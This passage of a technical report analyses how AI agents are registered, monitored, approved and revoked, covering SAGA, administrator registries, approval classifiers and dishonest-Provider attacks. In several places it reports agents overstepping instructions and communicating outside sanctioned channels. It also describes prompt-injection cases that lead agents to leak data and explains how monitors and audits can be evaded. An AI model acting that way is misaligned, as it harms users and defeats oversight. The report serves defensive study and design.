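The paper gives the share as less than 0.6% for "the fastest calendar task", but the email task was the fastest, and the figure matches that task. The delay is the same in all three rows because it corresponds to a single token. In the calendar conversation the researchers published, for example, the agent that started it sent only five messages.

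SAGA's delay makes up a larger share of the run time as models get faster. When Avizeh and colleagues ran the email task with Qwen-3.5, the model and the network together took 8.2 seconds. SAGA's 0.165-second delay would be about 2% of that time, still too little for most users to notice.

A large system also needs a Provider that can handle the load. According to the conference slides, a Provider whose database is split across seven groups of servers could support about 270 million agents. This appears to assume that each agent needs one new key a day, or 187,500 keys a minute in total. If every token lasted an hour, the same servers could support about 11 million agents. Longer-lived tokens reduce the load on the Provider but give an attacker more time, just as a larger quota gives an attacker more requests.

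### User and administrator registration compared

The administrator-run design by Narajala and colleagues and SAGA both have a central registry, but they divide the authority differently.

| | Administrator registration | User registration in SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits an agent | An administrator, after a review | Its owner, once the Provider has verified the owner |
| Who decides on access | Administrators, through policies for the whole company | The owner of the agent that receives the request |
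| Who is accountable | The administrator who approved the agent and the owner named in its profile | The person who signed the agent's record |
| Who can shut down a malicious agent | An administrator | Its owner; other users can only block it |
| What the center must be trusted with | Judging agents and tools, deciding on requests and issuing credentials | Verifying people, applying their policies and handing out keys |
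| What it covers | Agents and tools | Contact between agents |

An administrator's mistake can affect a whole company. In one of Narajala and colleagues' examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner and permits every code-scanning agent to use it. No SAGA user can do that to other people's agents, because each owner would have to admit the malicious agent separately. But this leaves the decisions to many owners, who often have no training in security. Syros and colleagues recognize that an attacker may talk a user into adding a malicious agent to a contact policy. Most participants in Song and colleagues' marketplace test chose a malicious server, so many owners would probably admit malicious agents too.

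Accountability also differs. If an approved agent causes harm in a company, the company can ask the administrator why the agent passed review. With SAGA, the agent can be traced to a verified person, but nobody has approved the agent itself. Tracing deters owners best when they can be identified and have something to lose. It helps less when the owner is honest and an attacker has hijacked the agent.

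Users need to trust the Provider less, in one respect, than the central party in an administrator-run system, because the Provider holds none of the agents' private keys and doesn't see their messages. It can still record which agents contact each other. In the version Syros and colleagues tested, the Provider also ran the certificate authority, so users relied on one organization to certify people's keys and keep the registry.

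A company could combine the two approaches. Administrators would approve tools and set limits on all the company's agents, and employees would decide which outside agents may contact theirs. SAGA doesn't register tools, so they would need a separate system anyway. The conference slides describe support for A2A, with signed Agent Cards and A2A messages carried inside SAGA's protected connections.

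### People, accounts and the Provider

SAGA's guarantees depend on the human check, which the Provider leaves to an outside service. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lacked effective verification. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program. Humans could also post while posing as agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that weak verification and poorly protected keys together made large-scale impersonation possible.

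A human check would tie each of those agents to a person, but SAGA's registration procedure does not limit how many agents one person can register. Under Carla's rule for Bob, 88 agents could obtain 100 keys each, or 8,800 in total. A budget for each person, in addition to the one for each agent, would limit that total.

Syros and colleagues also assume that attackers can't take over a user's account. Someone who stole Carla's passphrase would still need her private signing key to register a new agent in her name. But her signature doesn't cover the contact policy, so the thief could log in and change it to admit any agent.

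SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public network address at which others can reach it directly. This fits poorly with its focus on personal devices, because phones and home computers often share an address behind a router or a mobile network. Many users would need some kind of relay, which SAGA doesn't include.

The Provider has to follow the protocol. It may try to learn who contacts whom, but it must apply each policy as written and give out no more keys than the policy allows. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a dishonest Provider could skip the human check, hand out extra keys or ignore an owner's request to revoke an agent.

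## Monitoring, approval and revocation by administrators

A company administrator can shut down an agent without waiting for its owner, but someone first has to notice that the agent is misbehaving or no longer needed. Every tool then has to stop accepting the agent's credentials.

### An owner and four states

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a registry record an owner for every agent and distinguish four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. If a payment agent starts to behave oddly, an administrator can suspend it immediately and investigate afterwards. Retiring an agent ends its access but keeps its record, so an auditor who finds its ID in an old log can still look up what it did and who was responsible for it.

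Employees usually lose access when they leave or change jobs. The paper lists many more occasions for revoking an agent's access, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a detected injection, and a change of model or prompt. Other changes call for a new review. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may gain access to email when someone connects another tool, even though the agent's own code has not changed.

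Few companies seem to have a formal process for decommissioning agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that 21% had one. Token Security, which sells agent-security software, paid for the survey. Many agents keep their permissions and credentials after they are no longer needed, and nobody monitors them.

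### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the payment agent pays one of Ana's invoices. A useful entry for that payment, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:02:17 | Put events in order |
| Agent | payment-agent, acting for coordinating-agent | Find each agent's profile and owner |
| User | ana | Ask the person whose task it was |
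| Action | pay_invoice on the finance server | Identify the tool and the operation |
| Arguments | Invoice 7731, €1,500, supplier's account number | Compare the payment with the invoice |
| Decision and rule | Allowed by small-payments, version 6 | Read the rule as it stood that day |
| Credential | Token ID 5520 | Find the request that produced the token |
| Result | Paid, bank reference 88213 | Confirm that the payment happened |

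The log entry should record the rule's version because administrators change rules. If someone raises a payment limit in December, a reviewer needs the old text to judge a November payment. The entry should identify the token but not contain it, because anyone who can read the log could use a token stored there. The arguments may also be confidential, so the log needs its own access rules.

Servers should record the reason for each refusal in a fixed form. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires a log entry with a stable reason code whenever a server refuses a revoked credential. Administrators can then count these refusals, and a sudden increase suggests that someone is still trying to use a deactivated agent's credential.

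The agent shouldn't write these entries, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may describe its action wrongly. A gateway can record the actual call. The design by Narajala and colleagues has no gateway for calls, so the tool's server would have to supply the arguments and the result. A reviewer could use the token ID to match that server's record to the Monitoring service's.

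Many companies can't yet trace an action back this way. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 professionals in September and October 2025, and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all their environments. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey. Logs of registered channels can also be incomplete. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated outside sanctioned channels.

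### Reviewing permissions

The log also helps an administrator find permissions that an agent no longer needs. If an agent is allowed to use twelve tools but has called only four in the past 90 days, the other eight are candidates for removal. The owner should see the list first, since a rarely used tool, such as one for closing the year's accounts, may still be essential.

This kind of review misses an agent's use of its permissions for the wrong purpose. Narajala and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes, such as an agent requesting tools outside its usual pattern, even though they are on its allowed_tools list. An unusual request may come from an attack or a new assignment, and often only the owner can tell which.

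### Revoking a 15-minute token

Suppose the payment agent receives a 15-minute token at 10:00, and an administrator deletes the agent's registration at 10:04. The login server will issue it no more tokens. But if the finance server checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the existing token will work until 10:15. At one call every two seconds, the agent could make 330 more calls in those eleven minutes.

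Microsoft's Entra ID has the same gap, because a server that receives an ordinary Entra token validates it locally and doesn't consult Entra again, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). For example, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react after an administrator deletes a user's account, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Narajala and colleagues write that deactivating an agent immediately invalidates its credentials, but in their design this is true only for tools that check with the framework on each call.

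The company has several ways to close the gap:

| Method | When the token stops working | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check signature and expiry only | 10:15 | Eleven minutes of continued access |
| Ask the login server about every call | 10:04 | A delay on each call, and no work if the login server is down |
| Send the finance server a revocation notice | When the notice arrives, or 10:15 at the latest | Notices can be late or get lost |
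| Issue five-minute tokens instead | 10:05 | Three times as many renewals |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. That seems right for payments, where even one call after revocation can be expensive. But a few more minutes of access would do little harm for an agent that searches public documents.

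Notices are not fully dependable. Microsoft says its system aims to deliver them almost instantly but may take up to 15 minutes, so in the worst case a notice would reach the finance server no sooner than the token expired. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) points out that Microsoft also gives tokens under this system a longer life, up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. A lost notice could leave a revoked agent with access for more than a day.

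An administrator may see a revocation marked "delivered" while some gateways still accept the agent. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four of the gateways. They then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the revocation, but the four disconnected gateways never received it and allowed all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. The researchers fixed that proportion when they assigned the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures happen.

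In another test, an agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. When every gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 calls, and 145 of those changed files or databases. Liu and colleagues recommend that administrators count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent's calls and a separate check of the files and databases has found no new changes.

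How fast people act often matters more than the token's lifetime. If a company takes three hours to notice a hijacked agent and revoke its access, the eleven minutes left on its token lengthen the exposure by only about 6%. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives completed in June 2026 by the identity company Okta, 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey paid for by the security company Zenity, found that detecting and responding to incidents took hours or days.

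Because revocation is slow, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of operations per credential, much as SAGA's quotas do. A limit of 20 would reduce the payment agent's 330 possible calls to at most 20. The paper describes revocation as largely unsolved when agents have passed restricted tokens down a chain without contacting the login server, because there is no clear mechanism for notifying each holder.

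### Work that outlives the agent

Revoking an agent's token doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to other systems. Suppose a payment agent schedules a transfer for Friday and an administrator retires the agent on Wednesday. The transfer is already in the bank's queue and may not need the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can survive revocation, including delegated credentials, callbacks from other services and reservations. Canceling the task may not stop the work either, because a cancellation in both MCP and A2A is only a request.

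The proposed remedy is a final check just before an action takes effect, in this case when the bank is about to send the money. In tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that only withdrew the underlying authority. It did not go through in two runs that added the final check, in a run with a restart, or in one with a leftover process. Deleting everything the agent touched would be too crude, because a shared agent may also be working for someone else whose permission is still valid.

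If an outside service can't report what it has queued, Zhu and Wang's system returns "indeterminate", so the administrator knows to contact the service directly, for example by phoning a bank.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

A company can also ask a person to approve each risky action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

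Judging reviewers requires knowing how many dangerous requests they catch, because a high approval rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approved 97% at random would have a lower approval rate but would let through nearly all ten dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them that the study was about approvals, and partway through replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with repetition wearing people down. However, the testers had nothing at stake and might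 be more careful with their own files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong ones.

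Companies often rely on human approval. In a survey for Token Security, 38% of respondents said an agent exceeding its scope needed a person's approval, and only 11% said their systems blocked it automatically.

### Better requests, standing rules and classifiers

One remedy is to give the reviewer better information. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

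The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests on one of four screens:

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

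Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only rearranged the information, may also have helped, but the sample was too small to be sure. With the best screen, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long over each decision as with the simplest screen.

Users can also write standing permission rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with 54% when a model screened the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the user, and 40% when users had written standing rules.

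The rules failed mainly because participants put off most decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When they were asked during the day, they usually said yes. Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so some approvals may reflect a change of mind rather than inattention. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison. An administrator who writes firm rules for everyone avoids leaving these decisions until later, but somebody still has to handle the exceptions.

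Anthropic replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the tools' results, which might contain injected instructions. A fast filter checks each action first, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

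In the test with 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. An earlier version did worse on real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It missed about nine of 52 such actions (17%) and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. It usually identified the missed actions as dangerous but misclassified them as approved by the user. Anthropic conceded that switching to that classifier was arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

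Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company made the classifier the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

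People may also review an agent's work better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans because they disliked the approach rather than because it was dangerous, but they evidently read them. Approving a plan can't cover what an injected instruction makes the agent do later, so individual actions still need to be checked.

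*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for combining these methods. The system first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows actions that a rule marks as low-risk, and asks a person only about the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Ana's company might forbid payments to unknown accounts, allow agents to read invoices, and ask a person about the first payment to a new supplier.

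### The review queue

Reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a company's agents refer 2,000 actions a day to people. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 16.3 seconds per review with the simplest screen and 33.2 seconds with the best one. At those rates, the reviews would take about nine hours on the simplest screen and more than 18 on the best, the full working day of at least two people. If rules and a classifier settled nine in ten actions, one person could review the rest on the best screen in under two hours.

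Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an administrator for every registration can create a bottleneck, especially in large companies where agents change often. For example, a hypothetical company receives 20 requests a week for new agents and tools. If its 500 listed tools change as often as the public entries that Bharti followed, about 14 of them also need another review each week. At an hour per review, that is about 34 hours of work a week.

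If requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from request to decision as

*W* = 1/(*c* − *a*)

where *a* is the number of requests a week and *c* is the number the team can review.

| Hours for reviews each week | Share of time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | A third of a working day |
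| 40 | 85% | Just under one working day |
| 36 | 94% | Two and a half working days |
| 35 | 97% | One week |
| 30 | Over 100% | No stable average; the backlog grows by four a week |

Cutting the team's time from 40 hours to 35 makes the average wait six times as long. With 30 hours, 104 requests would be waiting after half a year, and a new one would take about three and a half weeks. Staffing the team so that nobody is ever idle therefore causes long delays.

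### Unregistered agents

A developer who faces a week's wait for approval can often paste an API key into a script and have an agent running the same afternoon. The agent then has no registry entry, no owner on record and perhaps the developer's full access. Okta warns that blocking unapproved tools leads people to hide their use even more unless the company also offers a quick way to get approval. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that repeated permission requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Neither statement measures how many people avoid registration because of delay, and the surveys below don't either. Still, a company would be wise to approve low-risk requests quickly, such as those for read-only tools with no confidential data, and reserve long reviews for agents that can spend money or delete records.

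Several surveys in 2026 asked whether organizations knew which agents they had. They include one by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which Dataconomy reported.

| Survey | Company behind it | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, published in February | Strata Identity paid | 285 | 21% keep a real-time inventory of agents; another 32% have records that aren't real-time |
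| Cloud Security Alliance, published in April | Token Security paid | 418 | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year |
| Okta, completed in June | Okta's own | 306 | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents |
| Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt | Saviynt co-published | 235 | 92% lack full visibility into their AI identities |

All four companies sell products for managing identities or agents, so they benefit from alarming results. They also asked different questions, which is probably why the share of organizations with a full picture ranges from 8% to 47%. But the share was below half in every survey.

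Confidence is a poor guide to whether an inventory is complete. In the survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents reported high confidence that they could see their agents, and 82% had found unknown ones, so at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. Some may have become confident because they had searched for and found the missing agents. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), so administrators could sensibly look there first.

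## When the administrator or the registry is compromised

An administrator who can add tools and write permission rules can also misuse both powers. Narajala and colleagues list this as a limitation of their registry: "We are assuming we always have a trusted administrator." Yet one of their two attack examples begins with a rogue administrator, and most of their safeguards fail against that attack. Someone who stole an honest administrator's account could do the same damage.

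### The false code scanner

In the example, the administrator registers an MCP server named SecureCodeAnalyzerV2. Its entry describes the server as offering "Advanced Vulnerability Scanning and Automated Fixes" and requests full access to all the company's code repositories. The administrator then writes a policy that permits every code-scanning agent to use the server on every repository. The agents find it, receive credentials and start work. As the server scans the code, it inserts backdoors, hidden ways for an attacker to get in later. If the company sells software built from that code, its customers receive the backdoors too.

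Narajala and colleagues call the policy change optional because an existing broad rule may already let agents use the server. Their access procedure might also require adding the scanner to each agent's allowed_tools list. Their example omits this step, but an administrator can do it too.

| Safeguard | Why it fails here |
|---|---|
| Registration by an administrator | The attacker is the administrator |
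| Signed registry entries | The registry signs the false description, so the signature is genuine |
| Filtered search and access checks | The attacker wrote the rule that both of them apply |
| Short-lived credentials | Agents receive a new one whenever they need to scan |
| Trust score | A new server with no known flaws can score well |
| Logging | The log records the registration and the new rule, but someone has to question them |

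Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. A scanner has to read code but doesn't have to change it. If the repositories had accepted only read requests from this scanner, it could still have copied the code but couldn't have inserted anything. An attacker can use the promise of automated fixes as an excuse to ask for write access. A company could instead let scanners propose fixes and have a programmer apply them.

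### A second approver and separate rights

Narajala and colleagues mention two-person review as one way to approve a tool before an administrator registers it, but they don't describe how the software would enforce it. Enforcement matters because the rogue administrator they describe bypasses the normal procedure. The registry would have to keep each new entry inactive until someone approved it from a second account.

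Requiring two administrators to register a tool can reduce the risk from compromised accounts. Suppose a hypothetical company has five administrators, each with a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. If any administrator can register a tool alone, the chance that an attacker gains that power during the year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If registration requires two administrators, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

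But an attacker with one account can submit the false scanner and hope that an honest colleague approves it. If the colleague approves it half the time, the yearly risk rises to about 5%, and half the benefit of the second approval is gone. The break-ins may also be related, for instance if all five administrators use the same infected program or one person can reset everyone's password.

A company can also divide the rights themselves, giving one team control of the tool registry and another control of the policies. A rogue member of the first team could then list the scanner, but no agent could find or use it until the second team wrote a rule for it. The separation works best when each rule names a particular tool, as Narajala and colleagues' sample policy does, because a rule that covered every tool tagged "security" would let agents find and use the scanner as soon as it was listed.

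### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Neither arrangement helps if someone changes the registry's database directly or deletes the evidence afterwards. An append-only log can expose both the change and the deletion. Web browsers have long relied on such logs in Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly records the certificates issued to websites.

Suppose a log contains four registry entries, A, B, C and D. Its operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and hashes those two results into a single value, the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. If the operator had altered or removed any entry, the root would be different. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

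The proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds one hash. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

An operator could still show one version of the log to agents and another to auditors. *Notarized Agents* (2026) addresses this with independent witnesses, who also sign the log. In its design, the services an agent calls sign receipts for its actions and send them to public logs, so an attacker who controls the agent and all the company's own records can't erase what an honest service has reported. If every service involved colludes with the agent's operator, the system can't detect what they make up.

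A log would have recorded the false scanner just as it would a genuine one, so someone would still have had to notice that it was false.

| Attack | Two-person approval | Separate rights | Append-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator lists a false tool and permits its use | Stops it if the colleague refuses | Stops it if the policy writer refuses | Records it |
| A policy writer gives a genuine tool too much access | Stops it if policies also need approval | Doesn't stop it | Records it |
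| Two administrators conspire | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if both hold the same right | Records both accounts |
| Someone alters an entry in the database | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Exposes it if agents compare entries with the log |
| An administrator deletes old records | Stops it only if deletion needs approval | Depends on who may delete | Exposes it if outsiders kept an earlier root |

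### A dishonest Provider in SAGA

In SAGA, owners rather than an administrator decide which agents may talk to each other, but a central service, the Provider, applies their rules. In May 2026, Laws and colleagues examined what an attacker inside the Provider could do. They divided it into three components: the protocol manager, which handles messages from users and agents; the access control engine, which decides whether one agent may contact another; and the database. They carried out 16 attacks, seven from the protocol manager, two from the access control engine and seven from the database.

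| Effect | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't join | 2 | The protocol manager changes Carla's password as she registers, so she can never log in |
| Nobody can trace an agent to a person | 1 | The protocol manager skips the human check |
| Private data leaks | 2 | The protocol manager saves email addresses and passwords for the attacker |
| Owners lose control of their agents | 2 | The protocol manager ignores a request to revoke an agent but reports success |
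| Forbidden contact succeeds | 4 | The database presents a contact policy that admits everyone |
| Permitted contact fails | 5 | The database deletes an agent's one-time keys, so nobody can reach it |

Some of this damage is hard to repair. SAGA allows each person only one account, so a corrupted registration can keep Carla out even after the Provider is working properly again. If the protocol manager has skipped human checks, every user may have to repeat the check. A leaked password may also give an attacker access to Carla's accounts on other services.

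Forbidden contact between agents can do harm within minutes. In one of Laws and colleagues' test conversations, a malicious agent asks Bob's agent for Bob's travel expenses, email address and bank account number "for reimbursement", and Bob's agent sends all three.

A small change to SAGA, making Carla's signature also cover her contact policy, would stop one of these attacks. The access control engine could then detect that the database had altered the policy, unless the engine was also compromised and ignored the signature.

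### Making the copies agree

A Provider that runs on several computers can survive the failure of some of them. It needs 2*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* crashes, and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* copies that send false information.

The difference comes from how many copies any two decisions must share. A system with *n* copies acts on *n* − *f* answers, because *f* copies may never answer. Any two decisions therefore share at least *n* − 2*f* copies, which carry the earlier decision forward to the later one. If copies can only crash, one shared copy is enough, which gives *n* = 2*f* + 1. If *f* copies may be dishonest, at least *f* + 1 must be shared so that one is honest, which gives *n* = 3*f* + 1. Protection against one dishonest copy therefore requires four copies, compared with three for one crashed copy, and protection against three requires ten instead of seven.

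Laws and colleagues' first defense replicates both the database and the controller (the protocol manager and access control engine) in this way. As long as no more than *f* copies of either part are dishonest, it prevents every attack in the table except the leaks, because agreement among the copies doesn't stop one of them from leaking the data it stores. An administrator who controls all the copies could compromise more than *f* of them, so different people or organizations should run them.

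The copies have to exchange many more messages, and the system handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA did. This is only a rough measure of how much reaching agreement slows the system, because the two systems used different database software, which may account for part of the gap. The test also replicated only the database, so a full version would probably be slower still.

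### Monitoring and auditing

The other defenses try to detect a dishonest Provider quickly instead of preventing every attack. Once they detect one, the operator reinstalls the affected component from a trusted copy, and users can pause their agents in the meantime.

In the monitoring system, the company that runs the Provider's cloud servers records each request and response and compares them with the changes in the database. If Carla revokes her agent and the Provider reports success, the matching change must appear in the database within 100 milliseconds. The monitor also looks for changes that nobody requested and recalculates whether each contact should have been allowed. In a 60-second test, it detected every attack after a short delay, and the Provider kept about 95% of its throughput on the most common requests.

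This moves trust to the cloud operator. Laws and colleagues cite insiders at cloud companies as one reason to worry about the Provider, and such an insider might also control the monitor. The monitor reads messages after decryption, so private data could leak from it too.

Users can audit the Provider without special access by sending it requests whose correct answers they already know. An auditor tries to register a person with invalid credentials, revokes a test agent and tries to reach it, and checks that two other pairs of agents can communicate only if their policies allow it. When audits made up a quarter of the total load, the Provider kept about 85% of its throughput.

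In the detection test, the auditor ran four checks every 15 seconds and the Provider misbehaved on 30% of requests. One check couldn't find anything because the test included no attack on the human check. The other three amount to one useful check every five seconds, so the expected number of detections after *T* seconds is

E = ⌊*T*/5⌋ × 0.3

The brackets mean that the division is rounded down. After 60 seconds there have been 12 useful checks, so the expected number of detections is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. The count in the test was close to this prediction.

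An attacker that misbehaves less often is much harder to catch. The table shows the same calculation for lower rates of misbehavior, assuming the checks are independent.

| Share of requests attacked | Expected detections in 60 seconds | Chance of at least one | Time needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 | 98.6% | About 1 minute |
| 10% | 1.2 | 72% | Nearly 4 minutes |
| 1% | 0.12 | 11% | 38 minutes |

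These figures also depend on the Provider treating auditors like everyone else. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use ordinary software and vary their timing so the Provider can't recognize them. But an attacker who only wants to reach Carla's agent doesn't need to recognize auditors, because the Provider can answer everyone else correctly. Only checks that involve Carla's own agent would reveal the attack.

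### Combining the defenses

The hybrid design by Laws and colleagues divides users and agents among several groups of servers, each with its own database. Sensitive agents go to a group that uses the 3*f* + 1 arrangement, and most others go to groups with monitoring. With ten equal groups, one compromised database exposes about a tenth of the records.

The team measured the delay with two agents in Europe and Asia, a controller on the US East Coast and a database on the West Coast. In the calendar task, the model and the agents' own messages took 8.9 seconds. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

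| System | Delay | Share of the calendar task's total time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAGA | 0.323 s | 3.5% |
| Monitoring or auditing | 0.33 to 0.34 s | About 3.6% |
| Replicated agreement | 2.452 s | 21.6% |
| Hybrid, with one replicated group in ten | 0.632 s on average | 6.6% |

The hybrid's average can be misleading because an agent in the replicated group still waits about two and a half seconds, while one in a monitored group waits far less. An extra two seconds is probably acceptable for a payment, but the low throughput is a bigger obstacle to protecting every agent this way.

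A company could apply the same methods to an administrator-run registry, for example by regularly requesting a forbidden tool to confirm that the registry refuses. But none of them would stop the false code scanner, because an authorized administrator registered it. Uncompromised copies of the registry would all store the entry, and a monitor would find that the database matched the request. These defenses detect software that deviates from its instructions, so a company also needs a second person to catch a bad instruction from an authorized one.

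### Directories without a single owner

Some researchers want to avoid a central registry altogether. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, argue that a central registry is a single point of failure and can tie its users to one company, and that infrastructure for the whole internet should not depend on one vendor's interests. The team includes developers of two alternatives, AGNTCY and NANDA, so it isn't neutral, but their objections are reasonable when agents belong to many organizations.

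AGNTCY's directory is the more decentralized of the two. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a system in which each organization can run its own registry and a shared index connects them. The index is a distributed hash table, a lookup table whose parts are spread over many computers. An agent looks up a skill, such as summarizing text, and gets the hashes of matching records. It then looks up where a record is stored, downloads it and checks that its hash matches, so the server that stores the record can't alter it unnoticed.

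AGNTCY uses Sigstore, a signing service, to show who wrote a record. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company login, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The searching agent then has to trust the login provider and Sigstore instead of the directory, and anyone who steals the publisher's account could sign a malicious record. Signing is also optional, so each searching agent needs a rule for handling unsigned records.

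The shared index is open to abuse as well. Muscariello and colleagues assume that the computers running it may inspect the data they handle but will follow the protocol. Laws and colleagues object that the design doesn't account for compromised computers. Hashes reveal when a record has been changed, but not when a compromised computer has left a legitimate agent out of the search results. An attacker could also flood the index with false entries. Muscariello and colleagues would limit this by requiring the attacker to host a real record for each entry, and perhaps later by limiting how quickly entries can be added. Operators can also admit only computers on an approved list, but someone has to maintain the list.

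### NANDA and its issuers

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) describes NANDA as a "quilt" of many registries. NANDA's own index holds only a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which points to a longer document stored elsewhere. That document lists the agent's abilities, and an outside issuer signs the claims. Issuers can be companies, consortia or certification authorities. The credentials they issue can expire in under five minutes, so a withdrawn claim soon stops working.

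The issuers therefore vouch for what an agent can do, so the index doesn't have to. The searching agent needs a list of issuers it accepts. A careless issuer can certify a false code scanner, just as a careless administrator can register one. Companies may also list only their own name in the index and direct searches to a registry they control, so the search again depends on the company's administrator.

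In practice, parts of NANDA are fairly centralized. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes an index with Google login and ownership controls, so someone who takes over an owner's Google account may be able to change that owner's listing. Singh and colleagues planned to establish the index at MIT under a consortium and also host it at 15 universities. More hosts would keep the index available if one failed, but wouldn't by themselves stop the consortium from making a bad decision.

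### The Agent Name Service

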